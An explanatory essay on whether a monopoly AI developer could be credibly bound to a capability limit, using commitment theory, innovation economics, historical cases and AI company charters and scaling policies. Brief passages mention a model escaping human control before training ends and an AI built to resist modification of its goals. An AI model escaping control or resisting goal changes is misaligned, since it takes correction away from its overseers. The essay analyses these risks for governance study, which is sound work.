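# Can a monopoly AI developer be credibly bound not to push capabilities?

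## What would it mean to bind a sole AI developer?

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. As of December 2026, several companies are frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they compete for customers, staff and *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI. A *sole developer* would be the only organisation, whether a company or a state project, able or permitted to develop frontier AI. If several companies or states owned or governed it together, it would be a *joint developer*. A sole developer would have no rivals to compete with, but it could still choose to develop more capable AI. Could it bind itself, or could others bind it, to stop at some level of capability, in a way that gave outsiders reason to believe it would stop?

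A sole AI developer could arise if one company merged with the others, or pulled so far ahead that the rest gave up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small early lead may compound into a much larger one. A government could also take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a legal route to a single American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The Defense Production Act lets the US executive control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government that used the act to monopolise compute could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company, though it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The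 remaining route is an international consortium, for which designs already exist and which the September 2026 calls to slow AI development have made somewhat topical.

A developer with a national monopoly may still have foreign rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might respond to a merger of Western projects by speeding up and centralising its own efforts. Most of what follows would apply only in part to a project with such a rival.

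### Training, internal use and release

*Pushing capabilities* here means training or building AI systems more capable than an agreed limit allows, whether or not the developer releases them. *Restraint* means keeping to that limit although going past it is possible and tempting. A developer that has run out of chips is not showing restraint. (Patell and Guest use the word differently, for a state's decision not to threaten the survival of other states with its AI.)

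A limit can apply to what a developer trains, what it uses internally, or what it releases, and a developer can keep to a limit on release while breaking one on training. A promise about release is the easiest for the public to check, but it covers the least. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophic risks could arise well before release. A thief could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or staff could misuse the model. A sufficiently powerful model could also escape human control before its training was complete, or speed up AI research until people could no longer monitor it reliably.

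Monopoly widens the gap between a developer's internal systems and its public ones. Competing companies have a commercial reason to sell their best systems soon, so their products show outsiders roughly what they can build. Forethought observes that a single project would lack this incentive. It could keep its public releases at the agreed level for years while using far stronger systems internally, including to build the next model.

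A limit on training is therefore the broadest option, but it is hard to write. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers and that the relation between training compute and performance is poorly understood. A developer could break a limit on capability by accident. A limit on compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is easier to state in advance, but compute only approximates the capabilities people worry about.

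### What makes a promise credible

A *credible commitment* is a promise that outsiders have reason to believe, because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking or repealing it. Much of the thinking goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) studied tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing a firm ceiling achieves little, since the seller knows that he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will not go above $16,000 is now true, and the seller can see that.

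The weak point, as Schelling also noted, is that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to the third party, unless the promiser has made bets with so many people that buying them all out is too expensive. An AI developer that had signed a penalty clause with one regulator would be in much the same position, except that the developer itself would want the release and might have a great deal to offer for it.

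A promise can fail even when it is made in good faith. A plan is *time inconsistent* if it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The classic treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), gives the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams. But people expect that once houses stand there, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. It does what is best in the circumstances at each step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

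The mathematics is short. Let a government choose policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods while the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and let S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measure how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds to policy. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan chosen in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

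(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term captures how the public's earlier behaviour depends on the policy it expects later. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so a government that decides afresh has no reason to count this effect. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that Kydland and Prescott found this problem in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot or conflicting goals to explain it.

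Others may make concessions in return for a sole developer's promise to stop at a capability limit. A rival state may close its own programme, or a legislature may grant an exclusive licence, because each expects the developer to keep its word. Once they have done so, the developer has already received most of what it stood to gain from the promise. Its managers can be sincere on the day they sign and still conclude, three years later, that one more training run would do more good than harm.

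Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone could see a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new rules on taxes and money take effect only after two years.

### Rulers who bound themselves

Governments have faced a version of this problem for centuries as borrowers, because a king can refuse to repay a loan once he has the money. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the principal, and demanded a renewal; the lenders waited until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this history to distinguish two ways a ruler can become believable, either by building a record of good behaviour or by accepting constraints that leave no room for bad behaviour. They found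 that the first had very seldom worked, mainly because of war. A ruler whose survival is at stake cares little about the terms of future loans, so reputation fails when lenders most need it.

The constraints came after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Parliament gained the right to audit spending and to veto changes to the terms of loans. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Two earlier kings had been removed, which made the threat of removing a third believable. Parliament also agreed to supply enough tax revenue, which took away much of the motive to default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast read as evidence that lenders' trust had risen sharply.

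Historians have disputed that reading. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports the critics' case that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. It then credits a different set of constitutional reforms. More relevant here, *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that giving several bodies a veto can improve credibility, but whether it does depends on the partisan interests of the veto holders. A board or a group of co-owners with power to block a training run would restrain a developer only if enough of them wanted to block it.

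The English case is an imperfect guide to AI, and two of the differences make an AI developer harder to bind. A lender knows when a loan has not been repaid, but a developer could carry out a training run without any outsider knowing. The king also had no standing army, and North and Weingast doubt that the opposition would have won the earlier civil war if he had had one. A developer with a large lead in AI might be harder to remove than the king was.

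### Hostages, and who holds them

A promiser can also hand over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. The economist Oliver Williamson set out this idea in the article *Credible Commitments* (1983) and developed it in the book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Schelling had mostly studied tactics for gaining an advantage over the other side, but Williamson reserved "commitment" for arrangements that support cooperation, which is the sense that matters for a developer trying to reassure people.

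His model concerns a buyer and a supplier. The supplier spends an amount k on specialised equipment that has no other use, and loses it if the buyer cancels the order. The buyer therefore posts a hostage worth h to itself, which the supplier receives on cancellation and values at αh, where α lies between 0 and 1. If h = k and α = 1, the buyer takes delivery exactly when a single firm that owned both businesses would have gone ahead. The buyer can still cancel, but does so only when cancelling is worth its full cost. That result is sensible for machine parts but less reassuring for an AI limit whose breach might cause harm far beyond any sum a developer could post.

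Williamson also warned that a holder who would profit from keeping the hostage has a motive to provoke a breach, or to allege one on a technicality. His example was a medieval king with two daughters, who might do better to surrender the ugly one because the captor would have less wish to keep her. A developer's bond would raise the same worry if the money went to the government that judged compliance.

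The holder of the hostage must also still want to carry out the forfeit when the time comes. If the hostage is the developer's licence, revoking it hurts the government, hospitals and companies that depend on the developer's AI. Monopoly makes this worse, because no other supplier could take over the work. The developer may therefore reasonably expect to keep its licence even if it breaks the commitment.

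Patell and Guest examine a modern form of hostage-giving, in which a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. They raise two problems that apply equally to a developer. In the *power shift* problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to whoever has much more powerful AI later. In the *type shift* problem, the people in charge are replaced or change their minds, so evidence of good intentions now is a poor guide to later intentions. They conclude that if it were certain that only the United States would obtain such AI, credible reassurance would be difficult, and only heavy policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it.

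### Three tests and an illustration

This literature suggests three tests for any arrangement meant to hold a sole developer to a limit: whether outsiders would see a breach, whether someone outside the developer can punish or stop the breach, and whether the limit is hard to repeal.

Outsiders can detect a breach only if they have a baseline to compare against. Schelling describes an American aid agency that announced in 1950 that it would reward European countries for sound policies with larger allotments. The agency had not fixed what each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a reward had arrived, and the plan was not very convincing. A developer's promise to go "more slowly than it otherwise would" would have the same problem. Even a precise limit requires separate assurances that the systems outsiders know about are within bounds and that there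 are no others, as Patell and Guest note in their own setting.

As an illustration, let G be the developer's gain from pushing past the limit, p the chance that outsiders detect a secret breach, L the penalty if they do, and R the loss from openly repealing the limit. A secret breach is worth G − p×L on average, and open repeal is worth G − R. The developer therefore keeps to the limit only while G exceeds neither p×L nor R.

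Suppose the developer gains G = 6 from pushing capabilities, secret cheating is caught with probability p = 0.5 and carries a penalty of L = 20, and repealing the rule costs R = 4. Cheating then has an expected penalty of 10 and a net loss of 4, while repeal leaves a net gain of 2. The developer therefore repeals the rule and has no need to cheat. Varying these numbers shows which fixes help.

| Case (G = 6 throughout) | p | L | R | Value of cheating | Value of repeal | Result |
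|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | −4 | +2 | Open repeal |
| Penalty ten times larger | 0.5 | 200 | 4 | −94 | +2 | Open repeal |
| Repeal three times costlier | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | −4 | −6 | Limit holds |
| Costlier repeal, weak detection | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | +2 | −6 | Secret breach |

Fines and inspectors do nothing in the second case, because the developer openly withdraws from its commitment. Public discussion of enforcement tends to focus on cheating, so open withdrawal is easy to overlook. It is a real possibility, since Anthropic has already dropped a published commitment to pause.

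The model assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, that a breach yields the same gain whether secret or open, and that all four quantities stay constant. The last assumption does the most to make the limit look credible. If the power shift problem is real, G grows as AI improves, while L shrinks once nobody is strong enough to collect it. A limit could therefore pass all three tests when adopted and fail them five years later, even if its terms stayed the same.

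### What changes when rivals disappear

Removing competitors should lower G somewhat. A company in a race gains from pushing partly because a rival would otherwise take its customers or reach some important threshold first, and a sole developer faces neither risk. If G in the illustration fell from 6 to 3 and nothing else changed, the limit would hold, since the losses from repeal would now exceed the gains. Some rivalry might remain, though, because teams inside one project can race each other, as Forethought points out.

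Having a sole developer would probably change the other quantities too, and it lowers p for several reasons. When there are several developers, outsiders can compare one company's models with another's and ask why a laboratory with twice the compute appears to have no better system. An engineer who reports a hidden training run can also hope to find work at a competitor, whereas reporting a sole developer may end the engineer's career. Forethought makes the related point that a single project leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

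Rivals can also punish a developer by encouraging customers who feel deceived to switch, which they have every reason to do. Companies may also compete to look safe, by scrutinising each other's systems or publishing safety research. Forethought's note argues that the checks on a single project would depend on policy rather than competitive survival, and so would be easier to reverse. In the model, the absence of rivals lowers both L and R. If R dropped from 4 to 2 and G dropped from 6 to 3, the developer would repeal the limit after all.

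The balance therefore depends on how fast G falls compared with the rest, and theory alone cannot settle that. Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western development would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this. One plausible advantage of a single developer is that inspectors would have only one organisation to understand. However, they would still have to rule out a second, hidden project, and they would have lost the people best placed to tell them about it.

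### Rigid and flexible limits

The arguments so far favour limits that are hard to change, but such limits can also be harmful. The people who set them will know less than their successors. A level of capability that looked dangerous may turn out to be safe, or a model just above the limit may be needed to defend against an attack or to test the safety of models already in use. Schelling warned that firm commitments risk trapping a party in a position from which nobody can rescue it.

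The most rigid way to bind the developer would be to build the limit into its AI systems, so that each generation refused to help create a successor without it. Patell and Guest consider this for their own purposes and find it technically daunting and dangerous. It would probably mean suppressing people's ability to modify an AI system's goals, and many researchers regard that ability as essential for preventing accidents. The same technique could also make badly chosen or malicious principles permanent.

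Flexibility also has a drawback, because loopholes that others can see weaken a commitment, as Schelling observed. A clause allowing the developer to exceed the limit "when necessary" would lower R almost to zero. The rule could instead specify from the start what kind of evidence would justify changing the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, proposes formal checkpoints at which a government project must present an affirmative case for safety before it goes further. How well this works depends on whether the evidence is hard to fake, and the science of evaluating AI models is still young.

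Recent theory gives some support to flexible limits. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator and a developer who decides, step by step, how far to take a technology. Because the regulator cannot commit in advance, the developer may stop early or continue too long to influence later rules. The paper calls a regulatory scheme time-consistent if no alternative way of continuing would dominate it after any possible history of the developer's decisions. It proves that an "adaptive speed limit" is the only scheme that is time-consistent and also meets a robustness requirement. So a regulator will not necessarily abandon a limit that adapts. But the regulator in the model must see the developer's past decisions to respond to them, and a secret training run would hide some of those decisions.

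The more important choice may be who can revise the limit. Kydland and Prescott allowed for emergencies, and the English settlement let the Crown act in a crisis if Parliament agreed. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could ask for a higher limit but could not grant it to itself. Stasavage's caution also applies here, because a legislature that relied on the developer for tax revenue or military strength might approve every increase the developer requested.

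## Would a developer without rivals still push capabilities?

A developer without rivals would gain less by exceeding an agreed limit, but how much less depends on why it wants more capable AI. Economists have argued about a similar question since the 1940s, when Joseph Schumpeter suggested that large firms with market power may innovate more than small competitive ones. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveys the later models and finds that they clearly predict opposite results under different conditions. The answer for AI therefore depends on which of those conditions a sole developer would meet.

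### Replacing its own profits

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow made what is still the standard argument that monopoly weakens the incentive to innovate. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from its present model and would earn 14 from a better one. It would gain only 4 a year by building the better model, because the new profits would replace the old ones. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. A newcomer that earns nothing today would gain all 14, so if the work cost the equivalent of 6 a year, the newcomer would do it and the monopolist would not. The newcomer earns the full 14 only if the better model is so good that the old one no longer limits what the newcomer can charge. Arrow showed that with a smaller improvement, the newcomer would earn less but still gain more than the monopolist.

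Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues more generally that a firm that will keep its sales whether or not it innovates has little reason to innovate. He says regulators should presume that a merger between two of only a few research rivals slows research. His example is Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies pursuing enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission chose not to challenge their merger, and Shapiro argues that his principles might well have led to a different decision. Antitrust economists consider slower research a harm of such mergers, but people who want an AI developer to hold back would see it as a benefit.

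However, the replacement effect weakens as the next system becomes more valuable. In the example, the newcomer gains 3.5 times as much as the monopolist (14 against 4). If the next system would bring in 1,000 a year, the newcomer would gain 1,000 and the monopolist 990. So the effect might discourage a sole developer from building a modest upgrade, but it would do very little to stop one that expected its next system to transform the economy, which is the case a capability limit is meant to address.

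Arrow's proof also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to develop a new product, because it can sell the old and new versions side by side. In one version of the paper's model, the monopolist has a stronger incentive than a competing entrant exactly when the new product is better than the old one. AI companies already sell cheaper and more expensive models to different customers, so this exception probably matters.

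### Racing and carefulness

A developer may fear the power a rival could gain from AI more than it fears lost sales. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

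The solution is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than watching another team win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting where the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

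"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI first, each of which can skimp on safety to get ahead. In the model, μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams choose complete safety when μ is at least e times n. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, those figures rise to 67 and 83 percent.

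Extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues regard such cases as very specific and favour encouraging teams to merge.

In this model, a team without rivals would gain nothing by cutting precautions, so it would choose complete safety. It would still build the AI, because the model doesn't include the option of not building it. The result gives some reason to expect a sole developer to be more careful, but not to expect it to stay below a capability limit. The model also assumes that a team knows how much risk it is running. A developer that underestimated the danger could push ahead even without rivals.

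### Keeping newcomers out

Arrow's monopolist faces no competition, even in the new product. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. The same monopolist earns 10 now and would earn 14 with the better model, but in this case a newcomer could build that model first. The newcomer would then earn 6, and the former monopolist, competing with its old model, would earn 5. The newcomer would therefore spend up to 6 to win, while the monopolist would spend up to 9, the difference between 14 and 5. Without the threat of a newcomer, the monopolist would spend only up to 4 on the same model, the difference between 14 and 10.

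This holds whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors would earn together, here 14 against 11. But it rests on strong assumptions. Those Gilbert lists in his survey include that whoever spends most is nearly certain to win, that a patent protects perfectly, and that newcomers have no other way in. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if the outcome of research is uncertain and the invention makes the old product obsolete, the monopolist again invests less than its challenger. For smaller improvements, Gilbert notes, it is easy to construct examples in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

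In some models of long research races, a leader that is far enough ahead does not need to speed up. It only has to make sure that nobody overtakes it. A sole developer in that position would push capabilities at whatever pace its potential challengers set.

The reason the developer has no rivals therefore matters. If the law effectively bars everyone else from frontier training, the developer doesn't need to push capabilities to stay ahead of newcomers. If it has no rivals only because it is ahead, stopping at a limit gives others a chance to catch up, so it might build stronger systems to keep its lead.

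### Outdoing its own products

A monopolist may also have to compete with the goods it has already sold. Ronald Coase described the problem in 1972 and Jeremy Bulow formalised it ten years later. In a simple example, a seller with no production costs has two patient customers, one willing to pay 10 for a machine that lasts for ever and the other willing to pay 4. The seller would do best to charge 10 and sell one machine, but after that sale it could earn another 4 by cutting the price. The first customer foresees the cut and waits, so the seller charges both customers 4 and earns 8. This is the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example. Coase's remedy was to rent the machines out, because a seller that still owns them bears any loss in their value.

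The same thing can happen with research. After selling one generation of a product, a monopolist can profit from a better one that makes the first less valuable, and customers who expect this pay less from the start. *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision* (Waldman, 1996) shows that a monopolist that sells its output can choose research that lowers its own total profit, so it would be better off if someone could hold it back. A later survey, *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (Waldman, 2004), argues that this version of the problem is more common in practice than Coase's, because a firm can make contractual promises about future prices more easily than about research.

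*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) is the best-known measurement of this effect. It models the market for personal computer processors using data from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD made 95 percent of sales. In a simulation without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 percent faster, because higher margins would have given it more to gain from selling upgrades. Replacements made up 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004, so Intel's new chips had to compete with its older ones. Consumers would still have lost about $12 billion a year, because prices would have risen by half. With enough first-time buyers, Intel would have depended less on upgrades and would have improved its processors more slowly without AMD than with it.

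Other models of durable goods give the opposite result. Fishman and Rob, in *Product innovation by a durable-good monopoly*, find that a monopolist introduces new products too slowly for society's good if it can neither shorten its products' lives nor give discounts to repeat customers. Hahn and Kim (2015), in *R&D Investment, Planned Obsolescence, and Network Effects*, find too little research when a product's usefulness depends heavily on how many people have it.

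This motive looks weak for AI. Developers mostly charge by subscription or by use, which is close to Coase's remedy. A customer who is content with last year's model keeps paying for it, so a sole developer would not need a new one to keep its income. That would change if the developer sold something lasting, such as robots with the model built in.

### What industry data show

The data partly support Arrow. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used the American patents of British firms to show that innovation follows an inverted U, highest at middling levels of competition and lower at both ends. They argue that competition discourages firms that have fallen behind but spurs firms that are level with each other, because each wants to pull ahead. The curve is steeper in industries where firms are closely matched. Later evidence is mixed, and *A Nobel for thinking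 about long-term growth* notes that some studies do not find the curve.

If the pattern held for AI, a move from several closely matched developers to one could slow progress considerably. A move from many to two might speed it up, so not every merger on the way to a monopoly would necessarily help. But the data compare ordinary industries with different levels of competition, none of which has a sole producer of something that governments regard as decisive for their security. Even if a monopoly developer innovated less, it would still be pushing capabilities.

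### Motives that need no market

Some reasons for pushing capabilities have little to do with profit. A government that controlled the sole developer could want stronger AI for intelligence work or weapons even if no other country was close, because it could use the AI against opponents who had none. It might also keep pushing because countries with a military lead tend to see that lead as temporary.

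Prestige seems to depend more on rivals. The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969, and NASA cancelled three planned landings the following year. Curiosity is harder to satisfy. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, later said a hydrogen bomb design had appealed because it was "technically sweet", and many AI researchers would recognise the feeling.

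The hope of doing good may be the strongest of these motives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a developer believed its next system would bring medical advances a year sooner, and that those advances would prevent 1 percent of deaths, it would conclude that each year of delay meant about 600,000 more deaths. The belief could be wrong, and the developer would have to weigh it against the risk of catastrophe, but the motive does not depend on having a competitor. Replacing a profit-seeking monopolist with a public project that aims to benefit society could even strengthen the motive, because a company counts only the benefits it can charge for. In Arrow's own model, society gains more from an invention than a monopolist does.

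### Would one project be faster or slower?

A merged project might also be better or worse at pushing capabilities, whatever its motives. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's note on a single Western project, weigh the speed gained from pooling everyone's compute against more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. They also say China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. They reach no firm view on the net effect.

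They add that a larger lead could give the United States more time to pause later, so moving faster now might allow more caution at the most dangerous stage. But if leaders had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they might find it harder to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

Several readers of the note thought merging would slow progress, one of them said massively. Another argued that the speed of research depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and which experiments to run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could achieve less than a well-run one. This reader thought a single project would probably be less well managed than the best of several competitors. Those behind the note tentatively agreed, but might change their minds if merging added a great deal of compute.

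The historical comparisons are hard to interpret. One critic pointed to nuclear fusion, where many groups pursued different designs in the 1960s before funding concentrated on one family of reactors and progress slowed. Someone else replied that fusion may have centralised because it was hard, and that better magnets and materials explain the recent revival. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was fast, but it replaced very little earlier work, so it mostly shows what happens when a government starts spending.

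A merged project would probably make slower routine progress, but that would not be a reason to trust it, because its managers could decide at any time to use its pooled compute for one very large training run.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's failure

The Manhattan Project is better evidence about motives than about speed. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from producing a weapon. Work at Los Alamos continued after that discovery and after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August.

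Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience once the German threat had gone. He had come to believe that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. Late in 1944, his superior, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve.

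In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right before discussing how to use the bomb. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some thought that leaving would hurt their careers. Robert Wilson, another physicist there, remembered Oppenheimer arguing that the world should know about the weapon before it settled the terms of the new United Nations. Richard Feynman said much later that he had never stopped to reconsider after Germany's defeat.

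The Manhattan Project's leaders had strategic reasons to continue, and by March 1945 stopping would also have been embarrassing. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation.

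Almost nobody stopped working on the Manhattan Project when Germany, the rival that had justified it, dropped out. This is an imperfect test, because the United States was still at war with Japan and most of the staff never saw the intelligence about Germany. The project also had other purposes by then, and the United States built far more powerful weapons after the war.

### What a commitment would have to overcome

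Commercial motives look easiest to deal with. A legal monopoly that rents out its models has no newcomers to keep out and little need to outdo its own products, although investors may still press it to grow. Fines or a profit cap could offset much of the remaining commercial motive.

Financial penalties are less effective against a developer that believes delay will lead to deaths, or a government that wants a military advantage. Larger penalties might not change either one's mind, so a commitment would have to take the decision away from them, for example by giving an outside body control over the chips. That body would have to have no desire for the stronger system itself. A national government would often be the obvious enforcer, but it may also be the party most eager for the developer to exceed the limit.

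## Can a charter or published policy hold a developer back?

A developer that wants to reassure outsiders usually starts by publishing a promise. It can put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, which courts will enforce, or in a policy on its website, which may have no legal force. Whether the promise holds depends on what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, who can amend the text, and who can sue if the developer ignores it. AI companies have written much more about triggers than about who can sue.

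### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

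OpenAI judges every part of that trigger: whether the other project has good values, whether it takes enough care and how close it is to AGI. No outsider has a say, and the Charter contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a project that is ahead of it and to assist that project instead. This promise has no effect on a developer without rivals, because there is no other project to assist. If it worked as intended, it would even help create a sole developer, since a leading laboratory would lend its staff and compute to the project that is ahead. That project would then have only the Charter's general mission to guide it, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a developer could cite that mission as a reason to push capabilities. The Charter itself argues that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have enough influence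 over AI's effects on society.

### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its mission more legal force. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's control doesn't depend on that stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

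The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan because they supervise charitable assets, but they negotiated conditions instead. Under those conditions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can order precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director also had to be off that board. OpenAI must also give notice of major changes to its governance.

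These are real constraints, but they fit a capability limit poorly. The power to halt is spelled out only for releases, not for training or internal use. The Foundation's directors were also largely overseeing themselves at first, because all of them except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Even a nonprofit board willing to use its powers may not prevail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

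Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Members of the public cannot sue on that basis, even if the company exists to benefit them. So the law gives this right to shareholders, who would often profit from a more capable model.

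The attorneys general are the more plausible enforcers, and one of them has already stopped a charity from selling a company it controlled. In 2002 the trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale to protect the local economy, and the trust gave up. The case shows that an attorney general can act quickly when voters care about the outcome. A lawsuit against a sole AI developer might be less popular if the state depended on the developer for jobs and taxes. It would also be harder to win, because a judge would have to decide whether another training run was bad for humanity.

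### How Anthropic's pause promise ended

Anthropic chose a more precise trigger for pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

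The pause was partly meant to motivate Anthropic's own staff. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that a company barred from training its next model until its safeguards were ready would have a strong reason to work on them. This seems to have worked for a while. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

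The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, the exception also applied if even one other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while making the case to the US government for regulation.

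Anthropic also dropped smaller promises. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It withdrew this commitment in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of breaking one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's web page on the policy's history had not highlighted the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page included it.

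In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved many of the harder requirements into the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

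### Reasons and reproaches

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

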